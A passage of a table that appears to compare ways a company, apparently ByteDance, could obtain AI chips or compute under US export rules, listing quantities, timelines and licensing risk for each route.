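| American designer | No figures for an AI chip | Video chips planned for the end of 2026, CPU for the second half of 2027 | Depends on whether BIS accepts the American company as the designer |
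| Manufacture in China | No figures for SeedChip | No date reported | US law may apply; risk of Entity Listing |
| Nvidia's H200 | Up to 100,000 chips licensed, each with a TPP of 15,832 | First deliveries in August 2026; shipments stopped by November 17 | Low if ByteDance meets the license conditions |
| Chinese suppliers | At least 50,000 Iluvatar chips reported for 2026; speed not given | Purchases under way | BIS has warned about using advanced Chinese chips |
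| Renting abroad | Up to 12,000,000 TPP per data center or linked group without the new license | Available now; larger existing arrangements need a license by February 17, 2027 | Low below the limit; above it, the operator needs a license |
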